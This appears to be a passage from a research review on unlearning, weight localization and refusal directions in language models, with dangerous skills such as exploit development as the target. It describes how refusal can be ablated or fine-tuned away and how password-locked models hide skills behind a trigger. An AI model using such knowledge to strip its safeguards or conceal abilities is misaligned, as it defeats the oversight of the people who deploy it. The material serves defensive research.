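Any of these can fail. Suppose early layers compute a memory address and a head near the end copies it into the answer. A search based on the final answer would give that head a high score, but deleting it would leave the address in the residual stream, where another head could read it. Most direct tests of the reasoning check whether targeting some other part would work as well, and nearly all of them target facts rather than skills.

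### Causal tracing and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, were the first to show how weak the link can be. They studied causal tracing, which locates a fact by damaging a prompt and then repairing the model's activations piece by piece. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter runs the noised prompt again, but overwrites the activations at one token and a few neighboring layers with their values from the clean run:

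tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* noised) ÷ (*p* clean − *p* noised)

If the repair raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They then overwrote each fact with a false one, using an editing method called ROME that makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored it by how far it raised the probability of the false answer:

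rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) ÷ (1 − *p* before)

Rewrite scores were not reliably higher where tracing effects were larger, as they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, which ROME's designers had chosen from average tracing results, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

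These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Average rewrite scores were above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the variation that the choice of layer explained. But the finding also held for a second model, a second dataset, other editing methods, and scores based on paraphrased prompts. The high scores are also evidence that a fact doesn't have to be edited where tracing finds it, since edits within layers 4 to 9 changed many facts that tracing placed outside that range.

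Erasing a fact is closer to unlearning than replacing it is, so Hase and colleagues also trained the model to give the right answer a low probability. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasure. It explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success across five versions of the task and four editing methods. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

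### Where a model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the kind of search is at fault. Causal tracing and similar methods, which they call output tracing, score components by their effect on the final answer. Earlier research suggests that models recall facts in two stages, lookup and extraction. For example, when a model processes an athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Output tracing tends to pick out components from the extraction stage, but Guo and colleagues wanted to edit the lookup stage.

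To find the lookup layers for athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, they used path patching, which corrupts the signal along a single route between two components. They first found the components that affected the answer directly, and then the MLP layers that affected it most through those components.

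Guo and colleagues retrained Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give false answers, updating only selected parts of each model. They added terms to the training objective to protect other facts and general text. They compared the lookup layers, the parts found by output tracing and a random selection, all with the same number of trainable parameters. They also retrained the whole model.

In one task, the researchers edited models to change the sport they gave for each of 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. To test relearning, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63 percent of the lost information after edits guided by output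 tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after output-tracing edits, so those edits had mostly changed how the model expressed the fact.

The relearning result comes from this task alone. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned the facts, whichever parts the researchers had changed. In another task, they reassigned every athlete in a sport to golf. Retraining on half of those athletes restored the other half, because the model could learn one rule for all of them. The choice of components also made little difference to the multiple-choice results on the golf task, although editing the lookup layers still worked slightly better. The golf task is the closest to removing a general ability, because it targets a whole category.

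*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports targeting stored knowledge. It identifies hundreds of "concept vectors", parameter vectors that each encode a particular concept, and finds that standard unlearning methods barely change them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

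### Random regions as controls

A localized edit can succeed because it changes the right weights or because it changes only a few. To tell which, researchers compare editing the located region with editing a random region of the same size. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They tried to remove a tenth of the set from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the original answers as examples to avoid.

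Lee and colleagues always limited training to 10 percent of the value vectors, the weights through which MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Three published methods ranked the vectors by activations, gradients or estimated contribution to unlearning. The researchers tracked forgetting and retention throughout training and summarized the trade-off as the area under a curve, where higher is better. Randomly chosen vectors scored higher than those chosen by any of the three methods in both models. In Llama, random vectors scored 0.529, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods. In OLMo, they scored 0.582, compared with 0.508 to 0.542.

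The localization methods might have failed to find the right vectors, so Lee and colleagues chose which vectors would store the knowledge. They first trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set while updating only a randomly chosen 10 percent of its value vectors. They then unlearned the forget set by updating either those vectors or a different 10 percent. The table gives the scores for four unlearning methods.

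| Method | Llama, planted region | Llama, other region | OLMo, planted region | OLMo, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Preference for a replacement answer | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In another test, each region was trained to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set, and the other region did about as well as the planted one.

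Edits to different regions can have the same effect on an answer because the residual stream adds the regions' outputs together. Suppose the planted region adds 3 to the score of a right answer. Unlearning can reduce that contribution to 0 or train another region to add −3, and the score will be the same. But the second edit only suppresses the knowledge, because the experiment froze the planted weights. The equal scores therefore show that location matters little for changing a model's answers, but they don't show whether it matters for removing knowledge.

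Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, similarly found that where a fact was stored did not predict the best place to intervene. They planted facts in Qwen2.5 7B through either its original weights or an added LoRA module, and their search nearly always identified which one held each fact. Yet unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of 36 facts, regardless of where they were stored. The storage location matched the better place to intervene in only 17 cases, about the rate expected by chance.

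They propose choosing weights by what the planned update would do. For a small step of size η, the change in error on any dataset is approximately

predicted change = −η × (gradient of the error on that dataset · direction of the unlearning update)

with both vectors restricted to the group of weights under consideration. Their score for a group is its predicted forgetting minus the larger of two predicted harms, one to the retain set and one to other protected behavior. They divide the result by the predicted change in neutral behavior, which lowers the rank of groups that would change everything at once.

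In a test on TOFU-based data, this method (with an optional revision of the chosen groups during training) beat random selection by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. It beat one published localization method by 0.136 with NPO and 0.298 with SimNPO. Random selection also did much better than that published method, and it outperformed six of the eight other alternatives with both training objectives. The best groups also depended on the objective. Selections of equal size for NPO and SimNPO overlapped by only 0.143 (groups in both divided by groups in either).

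### Planted data under attack

To find out whether location matters for removal, researchers have to try to recover the removed knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. When each group could update only 1 or 2 percent, the models did not memorize enough. In preliminary tests, scattered single weights worked about as well as whole heads and neurons, which fits the suggestion that many places could store a fact.

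The researchers then measured whether unlearning changed the planted weights more than others. Their precision score is the probability that a random planted weight shows stronger signs of targeted change than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that select where to edit, scored 0.500 on email addresses in the smaller model, and SimNPO scored 0.515. OracleGrad, a comparison method that was given the locations of the planted weights and edited only those, scored 0.915.

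Boglioni and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by training them to answer questions about other people, then asking about each forgotten person up to 200 times. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked many of the forgotten email addresses, SimNPO models leaked fewer, and OracleGrad models leaked the fewest. Before the attack, MemFlex and OracleGrad had looked equally successful in the seven-billion-parameter model. With either method, only 1.6 percent of the tokens in the model's answers matched the forgotten addresses, and the MMLU score fell by 1.5 points.

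OracleGrad had no advantage over SimNPO for phone and driver's license numbers, although SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points. OracleGrad also used a different training objective from the other methods and could change fewer weights. Training a random region of the same size with the same objective would have shown how much of OracleGrad's robustness came from location. Lee and colleagues included such a control but judged the models by their outputs, without an attack. Guo and colleagues combined random controls with relearning, but they had to infer where their models stored the facts.

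*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how closely the squared changes in a model's weights align with each weight's importance to the forget set relative to the retain set. It then does the same for importance to the retain set relative to the forget set. The difference between the two alignments predicts how well an unlearned model resists relearning. Nearly every weight has some importance to both sets, so the measure doesn't require a region that matters only to the forgotten knowledge.

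### When an edit can only reduce

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) found that random locations worked much worse than selected ones. The method freezes the original model and adds small networks that multiply selected coordinates of the residual stream by gates between 0 and 1. It selects the coordinates in the last four layers that vary most across the forget set. Training closes the gates on forget inputs and opens them on retain inputs. Gating an equal number of random coordinates in the same layers left the models behaving almost like the originals.

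The kind of edit probably explains the difference from Lee and colleagues' result. A gate can only shrink what is already at its location, whereas retraining can change weights so that they cancel a signal from elsewhere. Ablation is similarly limited, which is why ablating random sets of heads or weights did relatively little damage in earlier experiments. Location therefore seems to matter more for deleting parts of a network than for retraining them.

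However, Prenkaj and colleagues' random control doesn't fully separate the effect of location from that of general importance. Closing gates on highly variable coordinates may disturb a model more than closing them on average ones, whatever the coordinates represent. Selecting by variation on the retain set would have picked 27 to 59 percent of the same coordinates, depending on the model. A stricter control would close gates on the coordinates that vary most on the retain set.

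In a test on real people, the method reduced recall under adversarial prompts to 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the next best method. Prenkaj and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but the original weights still contain it, and deleting the added networks would restore it. They chose the last four layers based on earlier research and did not test that choice.

### Choosing whole layers

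Other methods choose more coarsely, looking for the best layers to update. KUnBR, the method in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), estimates each layer's "knowledge density", or how much harmful knowledge its parameters hold. After a first round of unlearning, it re-inserts the densest blocks of layers for another round. Re-inserting only the layers nearest the output produced no significant further forgetting, and choosing by density worked better than the fixed alternatives. *FIT to Forget* (2026) instead ranks layers by ablation score for each unlearning request and updates the top quarter.

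The best region is fairly broad in some of these experiments. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) kept the objective fixed and varied which of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers it updated. Updating one late layer reduced a score for remaining knowledge from 5.80 to 2.35. Updating eight layers, mostly middle and late ones, reduced it to 1.30 with no loss on the utility score. Updating twelve layers, including early ones, reduced it only to 1.28 and slightly lowered utility. Updating only early layers tended to give worse results on both scores.

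*KUDA* (2026) finds tracing useful for choosing layers. Unlearning balanced forgetting and utility better in layers where tracing found a strong MLP effect than in layers where attention dominated. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result that the layer mattered a great deal but the tracing effect for an individual fact did not. Tracing can identify a generally suitable part of the network without showing where a particular fact is best removed.

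Toxicity is a disposition, and reducing it seems to require changing several layers at once. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* found little improvement from updating one or two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Updating three or more reduced toxicity further on average, but results varied widely between groups of the same size. The best groups often included middle and later layers. Scoring layers one at a time could miss groups that work well together.

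### From facts to composite skills

Cancellation should also be possible for composite skills, because it depends on how layers add to the residual stream, not on what the model has learned. A trained edit could stop a model from developing exploits while leaving the mechanism for that skill intact elsewhere in the network. Random controls matter even more for composite skills than for facts, because slight damage compounds over the many steps of an exploit.

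Output tracing's bias toward the last stages probably carries over too, and could do more harm, because the last stages of writing an exploit include producing valid code, which ordinary programming also requires. The heads that Bair and colleagues found for word problems seem to fetch numbers, which suggests that a search can easily find a step shared with other tasks.

The advantage of editing lookup layers may not carry over to exploit development. An athlete's name gives the model a definite point at which to retrieve a sport, but exploit development has no single point like this. It may involve some lookups, such as recalling a technique for defeating a particular defense, and those would be reasonable targets. The rest is reasoning about an unfamiliar program, which uses skills the developer wants to keep.

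The experiments with planted facts may also understate the importance of location. One invented person's email address doesn't depend on another's, so almost any sufficiently large set of weights can store it. But a step that combines other skills can only run after their results are available, so in the hand-designed parity network, the three combining neurons had to come after the layers that computed the separate parities. A real model may have fewer places for such a step than for a fact, although it could also contain several copies of the step.

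A decisive experiment would plant the combining step of a composite skill in known weights, after training the component skills throughout the network. Researchers would then unlearn the composite skill in copies of the model, updating one of these regions in each:

- the planted weights
- the weights that a search selects
- random weights from the same layers
- all weights

The first three regions would have the same number of trainable weights, and all copies would have the same training objective. The researchers would compare the copies at equal damage to the component skills and to a harmless task of similar length. They would then briefly retrain each copy on the composite skill, alongside a model that had never learned it. Running the experiment with both ablation and retraining would test whether location matters mainly for deletion. Michaud and colleagues' parity task would allow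 a first version that needs little compute.

If removing the skill from the planted region worked no better than removing it from a random one before relearning, but the skill then returned more slowly, location would matter for removal even though ordinary tests would not show this. If the skill was hard to relearn after removal from the planted region but not after removal from the searched region, the search method would be at fault. If the skill was just as hard to relearn after removal from a random region as from the planted one, finding the skill would not have helped the developer remove it.

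## Why refusal can follow one direction while capabilities are spread out

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, whether the model refused a harmful request depended largely on a single direction in its activations. This well-known result seems to conflict with the evidence that abilities are spread over many shared components. But refusal is a disposition, and a disposition to decline takes up much less of a network than a skill does, so the result doesn't suggest that exploit development also has a direction of its own.

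### A decision and a mapping

Refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision. Thousands of different requests should all lead to "decline", and the rest of the network needs little more than that decision to begin an apology. A single number can represent the decision, high for declining and low for helping. Every later layer can use this number because it is in the residual stream.

A single direction can't summarize debugging, because different programs need different repairs. The model has to pass on which variable is at fault, on which line and under what condition. If a layer read only one direction and wrote along only one, much as a single neuron does, two programs that need unrelated repairs would get the same repair at different strengths. Later layers could in principle treat strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as codes for different repairs, but each added repair would make the codes harder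 to tell apart, and the network has thousands of other directions available.

An invented network shows what follows for removal. It repairs four kinds of fault and declines forbidden requests. Its middle layers produce five numbers. The first four, *a*₁ to *a*₄, stand for the four repairs, and the right one is 1 while the others are 0. The fifth is a gate *g*, which is 1 for a forbidden request and 0 otherwise. The last layer chooses the output with the highest score:

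score of repair *i* = *aᵢ*  score of declining = 2*g*

| Change to the activations | Allowed requests | Forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Repairs all four faults | Declines |
| *g* fixed at 0 | Repairs all four faults | Repairs all four faults |
| *g* fixed at 1 | Declines | Declines |
| *a*₁ fixed at 0 | Repairs three faults | Declines |
| Average repair direction ablated | Repairs all four faults | Declines |

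The last row simulates a search for a "repair direction". If the four repair numbers are all zero on ordinary text, the average difference between repair requests and ordinary text points along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Ablating that direction removes what the four repairs have in common but preserves the differences between them, which the skill depends on. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the first repair still has the largest number.

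Fixing *g* at 1 stops every repair, yet *a*₁ to *a*₄ remain correct. So *g* controls the repairs, but they are stored elsewhere. A behavior is controlled wherever a small change can turn it on or off, and it is stored in the weights that compute it. In a real model, finding where a behavior is controlled does not necessarily show where it is stored.

### A late addition to a finished model

The way models are trained also makes a simple switch for refusal more likely. Developers usually teach a model to refuse after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text, using far less data. By then the model can already recognize many kinds of harm and write a polite apology, so the smallest change that produces refusal is to connect that recognition to the apology.

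*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed this process in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish copies of it from many stages of training. The study compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The model's directions for moral content settled during pretraining, reaching a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretrained form. Fine-tuning then rotated them once, to 0.757, and later stages left them there.

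The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model, about twice the value expected by chance, and this similarity didn't grow over the last part of pretraining. The final refusal direction was among the 10% of directions along which the model's activations vary least. A change confined to such a direction would interfere with few other abilities.

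However, fine-tuning seems to amplify a tendency to refuse that pretrained models already have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which pretrained models refused a substantial share of requests. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory forum post, provides similar evidence. Harmfulness directions taken from late pretraining had modest effects on the finished chat model, while those taken from any later stage had much stronger effects.

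Adding refusals can still damage a model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters to decline both questions beyond their knowledge and harmful requests. The models kept their general ability when they learned the knowledge refusals first, but the reverse order reduced it substantially.

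### Recognizing harm

The invented network is given its gate value, but a real model has to work out whether a request is harmful, which is itself a skill. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. At the last word of a user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model then gave the wrong response. At the end of the full prompt, after some formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1.

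Zhao and colleagues tested what the harmfulness and refusal directions do by asking models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, models normally answer "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal direction doesn't alter the model's judgment of harm.

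The second half of this test is weaker than the first. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post about the study pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as refusing. The refusal direction seems to make negative words more likely in general, so it would produce "No" for the cake whether or not it changed the judgment. A harmful request is more informative. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a signal for harm should do. Results for the harmfulness direction are also mixed. Reblitz-Richardson reversed 33 percent of replies in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, but an initial effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions.

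Fine-tuning provides separate evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal signal of harm hardly changed. The training changed how the models responded to harmful requests but left most of their ability to recognize them. A detector built on the harm signal recognized 75 percent of a set of harmful requests phrased persuasively enough to get past Qwen2's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, recognized 17.8 percent.

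That ability does not follow a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions vary less. One would expect this if recognizing a fraudulent email and recognizing a dangerous chemical recipe draw on different knowledge but lead to the same decision to refuse.

Many components also contribute to the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3-7B, the most important attention head supplied 11.7 percent of the heads' measured effect, the top ten supplied 45 percent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. MLP blocks provided 38 percent of everything written at the point of decision. So components spread widely across the network can produce a one-dimensional result, and searching for heads would not locate refusal in one place.

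In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of the model's moral knowledge affects its decision to refuse. The test involved swapping parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs, and measuring how much of the effect remained when swapping only the main moral directions. Swapping 16 directions reproduced 66 percent of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments but 24 percent of its effect on refusal, and the refusal figure stopped rising after three directions. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, although the estimates are imprecise because there were so few pairs.

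In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment. Suppressing refusal lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, whereas random ablations of the same kind left it at 75. In OLMo-3, suppressing refusal lowered accuracy only from 75 to 73 percent. Refusal can thus be entangled with the knowledge behind it, even if the two separate cleanly in another model.

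The separation between detecting harm and refusing matters in practice for multilingual models. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, which refuses harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages. The model still detects the harm in those languages, and its harmfulness directions in English and the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.90 in the middle layers. But the change in activations that accompanied an actual refusal came late in the network and was almost at right angles to those directions, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

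Strengthening the harmfulness signal once, while the model processed the prompt, had no effect on the output, because the change faded within about two layers. Strengthening it at every step of generation made the model refuse 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4 percent of harmless ones. Editing the individual attention heads that seemed most responsible for the late change had no measurable effect. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar late stage in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but didn't test whether refusal also builds up during generation in that model.

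The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies across models and layers. *HARC* (2026) found the two directions closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and furthest apart in the late layers. Kompella and Mahajan found them nearly at right angles throughout Sarvam-30B. Because the two studies used different models and constructed the directions differently, a single cosine similarity is weak evidence about refusal in general.

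### Cones and multiple directions

Later studies have also cast doubt on the idea of a single refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. Two basic directions at right angles, for example, give a quarter of a plane. Every direction in a refusal cone should affect refusal. The weakest directions had less effect in cones with more dimensions, though this drop was smaller in larger models.

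Several working directions don't necessarily mean several switches. Suppose that later layers measure refusal as *x*·*w*, where *w* has length 1. Adding *α* times another direction *d* changes the measurement by

change = *α* (*d*·*w*)

so any direction that overlaps with *w* can induce refusal if the push is strong enough. With a cosine of 0.5, it takes a push twice as strong.

This may explain a puzzling result from Joad and colleagues. They derived directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as a person. The directions in Gemma typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering Gemma along any of them made it refuse at least 92 percent of harmful requests and at least 93 percent of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they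 made the model refuse. One made it stress that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

Pushes this strong bring almost every refusal rate near its maximum, which leaves little room for differences. Joad and colleagues found more variety when they ablated directions instead. After they ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The features they found with sparse autoencoders appeared to include a common core, active in many kinds of refusal, and a long tail specific to particular topics and styles.

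*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two of these styles in Gemma 2 9B. Strengthening one group of 250 features made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions in the language of content safety, as if a topic like learning Spanish were dangerous. Strengthening another group produced 7 refusals phrased as remarks about the model itself. Random features produced no refusals in 150 attempts. The evidence for two mechanisms is incomplete, because ablating the second group had no clear effect on the refusals it was supposed to support.

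Son and colleagues propose that different kinds of refusal share an initial decision to refuse, followed by a choice of reason, which would fit these results. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, matched so that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety differed as little as possible in topic and wording. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had peak cos similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 and diverged further in later layers. A classifier trained on safety refusals also classified 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 percent of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent.

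The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from Wollschläger and colleagues. They showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because ablating one in early layers can weaken the other in later layers. They then found several directions that each influenced refusal but barely affected each other anywhere in the network. In a small Gemma model, the effects of these directions added up. However, each further direction had less influence, and the search used the same target answers for all of them, so it may have missed some mechanisms and exaggerated the similarity of others.

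*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether yes-or-no behavior needs only one direction. The researchers count the directions needed to induce a behavior and to suppress it. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, one direction was enough for refusals that came from safety training. But when the researchers instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion, even five directions could not reliably control the refusals. Suppressing them mostly failed in Llama and made Qwen's writing incoherent.

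Refusing on instruction and refusing for safety look nearly the same from the outside, so the yes-or-no form of refusal can't be the whole explanation. Refusing on instruction is one use of the general skill of following instructions, while safety refusal has had its own training. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found is therefore best understood as an effective control for one trained disposition, not as the location of everything a model uses to refuse. Ablating it also has side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that this lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating their own direction, which they had trained to preserve normal answers, lowered it to 56.7.

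### Suppressing a skill with one direction

A single direction can suppress a broad skill as well as a simple disposition, so control by one direction is not good evidence of how a behaviour is stored. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, tried this with programming in Llama 2 7B. They subtracted the model's average activation on code from its average activation on ordinary text, then added the result to the residual stream at one layer while the model was running.

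A weak push reduced the number of tokens the model predicted correctly by 10 percent for code and 3 percent for text. A stronger push reduced it by 40 and 20 percent. Suppressing Python alone was as hard as suppressing code in general. As a control, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the vector, which keeps its size but destroys its direction. The shuffled vectors were about as selective as the real ones at the less successful layers, so some of the damage there was unrelated to code. Pochinkov and Schoots's method of deleting neurons separated code from text considerably better.

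The vector suppresses Llama 2's programming skill, which returns in full as soon as the vector is removed. This doesn't imply that the model stores programming in one direction. The vector moves the activations toward those typical of prose, so later layers are less likely to use what the model knows about code. The feature clamping and rank-2 edits in earlier experiments may have worked similarly.

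Researchers can also deliberately make a whole skill depend on a switch. A password-locked model is trained to perform badly at a skill unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the skill seems absent to a user, though the model has everything it needs to perform it. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning such models on correct demonstrations brought the locked skill back.

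*Activation Flow* also describes a study by Sinii and colleagues, who froze a model's weights and used rewards for correct mathematical answers to train one added vector per layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 131,000 numbers. Because the vectors are the same for every problem, they can't contain the steps of a particular calculation, so any improvement has to come from drawing out abilities already in the frozen weights.

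Many agents also have single directions that control narrower choices than refusal. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) constructs a separate vector for each of an agent's tools to discourage the agent from using that tool. One direction might control whether an agent runs a web search, but not its ability to write a good query or judge the results. An agent that has stopped searching may still have both abilities.

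### Changing a disposition and removing a skill

A disposition that depends on a simple control is easy to add or remove. Developers can add refusals to a finished model with a little extra training, and someone with the weights can remove them with a similarly small change. Neither has to rebuild the knowledge the refusals depend on. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models could still recognize harm after they stopped refusing, and a model can likewise keep its ability to develop exploits after it is trained to refuse.

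Removing the skill would require finding the weights that perform its specialist steps, since no single number controls them all. But once those weights were really gone, nobody could restore the skill by resetting one number, and the model would have to learn the missing steps again.

A developer who finds a direction that stops a model from writing exploits should therefore first suspect that it is a switch controlling whether the model uses the skill. The same suspicion applies to unlearning methods that disrupt activations on hazardous text. To check, the developer can briefly fine-tune the model on harmless examples of complying with requests, none of which contain exploits. If the model starts writing working exploits again, the skill must have been there all along, because the new data couldn't have taught it. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because a different kind of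 training might still have turned the skill back on.

A safeguard that makes a model refuse only exploit development would be harder to build than a switch for refusal in general. The model would have to distinguish exploit development from debugging, and the two can look alike for many steps. Adjusting the shared refusal direction would also affect refusals on other topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area may weaken its refusals in others, because refusal signals are common to many topics while harmfulness signals are more specific. To block only exploits, a developer has to change which requests trigger refusal, and this depends on the model's distributed ability to recognize exploit requests.

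## Gradient routing: deciding during training where a skill is learned

Developers can choose where in a network a skill is learned, instead of searching a finished model for wherever training happened to put it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this by controlling which weights each training example can change. For example, a developer could reserve part of the network for exploit development, let examples of exploits train only that part, and delete it when training ends.

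### One masked update

The method has four steps:

1. Label the documents or individual tokens that teach the unwanted skill.
2. Run each example through the whole network and calculate the gradient as usual.
3. Multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the label, and update the weights.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

For a weight *w* and an example with a given label, the update is

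new *w* = *w* − η × *m*(*w*, label) × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the error, η is the step size and *m* is the mask. In the simplest version, *m* is 0 for general weights on forget examples and 1 in all other cases.

A small network with two general weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and one reserved weight, *r*, shows the effect:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *r x*₃

Suppose the weights start at 0.3, 0.1 and 0. An exploit example has inputs 1, 2 and 1, and its correct output is 1. The network gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.5, which is too low by 0.5. If the error is half the squared shortfall, each weight's gradient is −0.5 times its input, so the gradients are −0.5, −1 and −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weights change as follows.

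| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *r* | Output | Output without *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After an ordinary update | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| After a masked update | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Deleting *r* after the masked update removes everything the network learned from the example, whereas after the ordinary update most of it would survive in *w*₁ and *w*₂. But the network also learned much less from the masked update, because only one weight changed instead of three.

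Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to the gradient at a neuron's output, which blocks learning in the weights that feed the neuron. The mask can also take values other than 0 and 1. A negative value reverses the update, so a forget example pushes the general weights away from the skill.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add neurons to some of the network's layers, train the model from scratch while routing the forget examples to the new neurons, and then delete those neurons. A few steps of training on retain data repair some of the damage from the deletion.

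They first tried this in 2024 on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set contained every story with a word such as "tree" or "forest", about a fifth of the total. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and set a mask for each word. Training on "the", which is common in all the stories, could update every weight normally. The mask was strongest for "tree", with a value of −0.75 for the original neurons, and intermediate for "bird".

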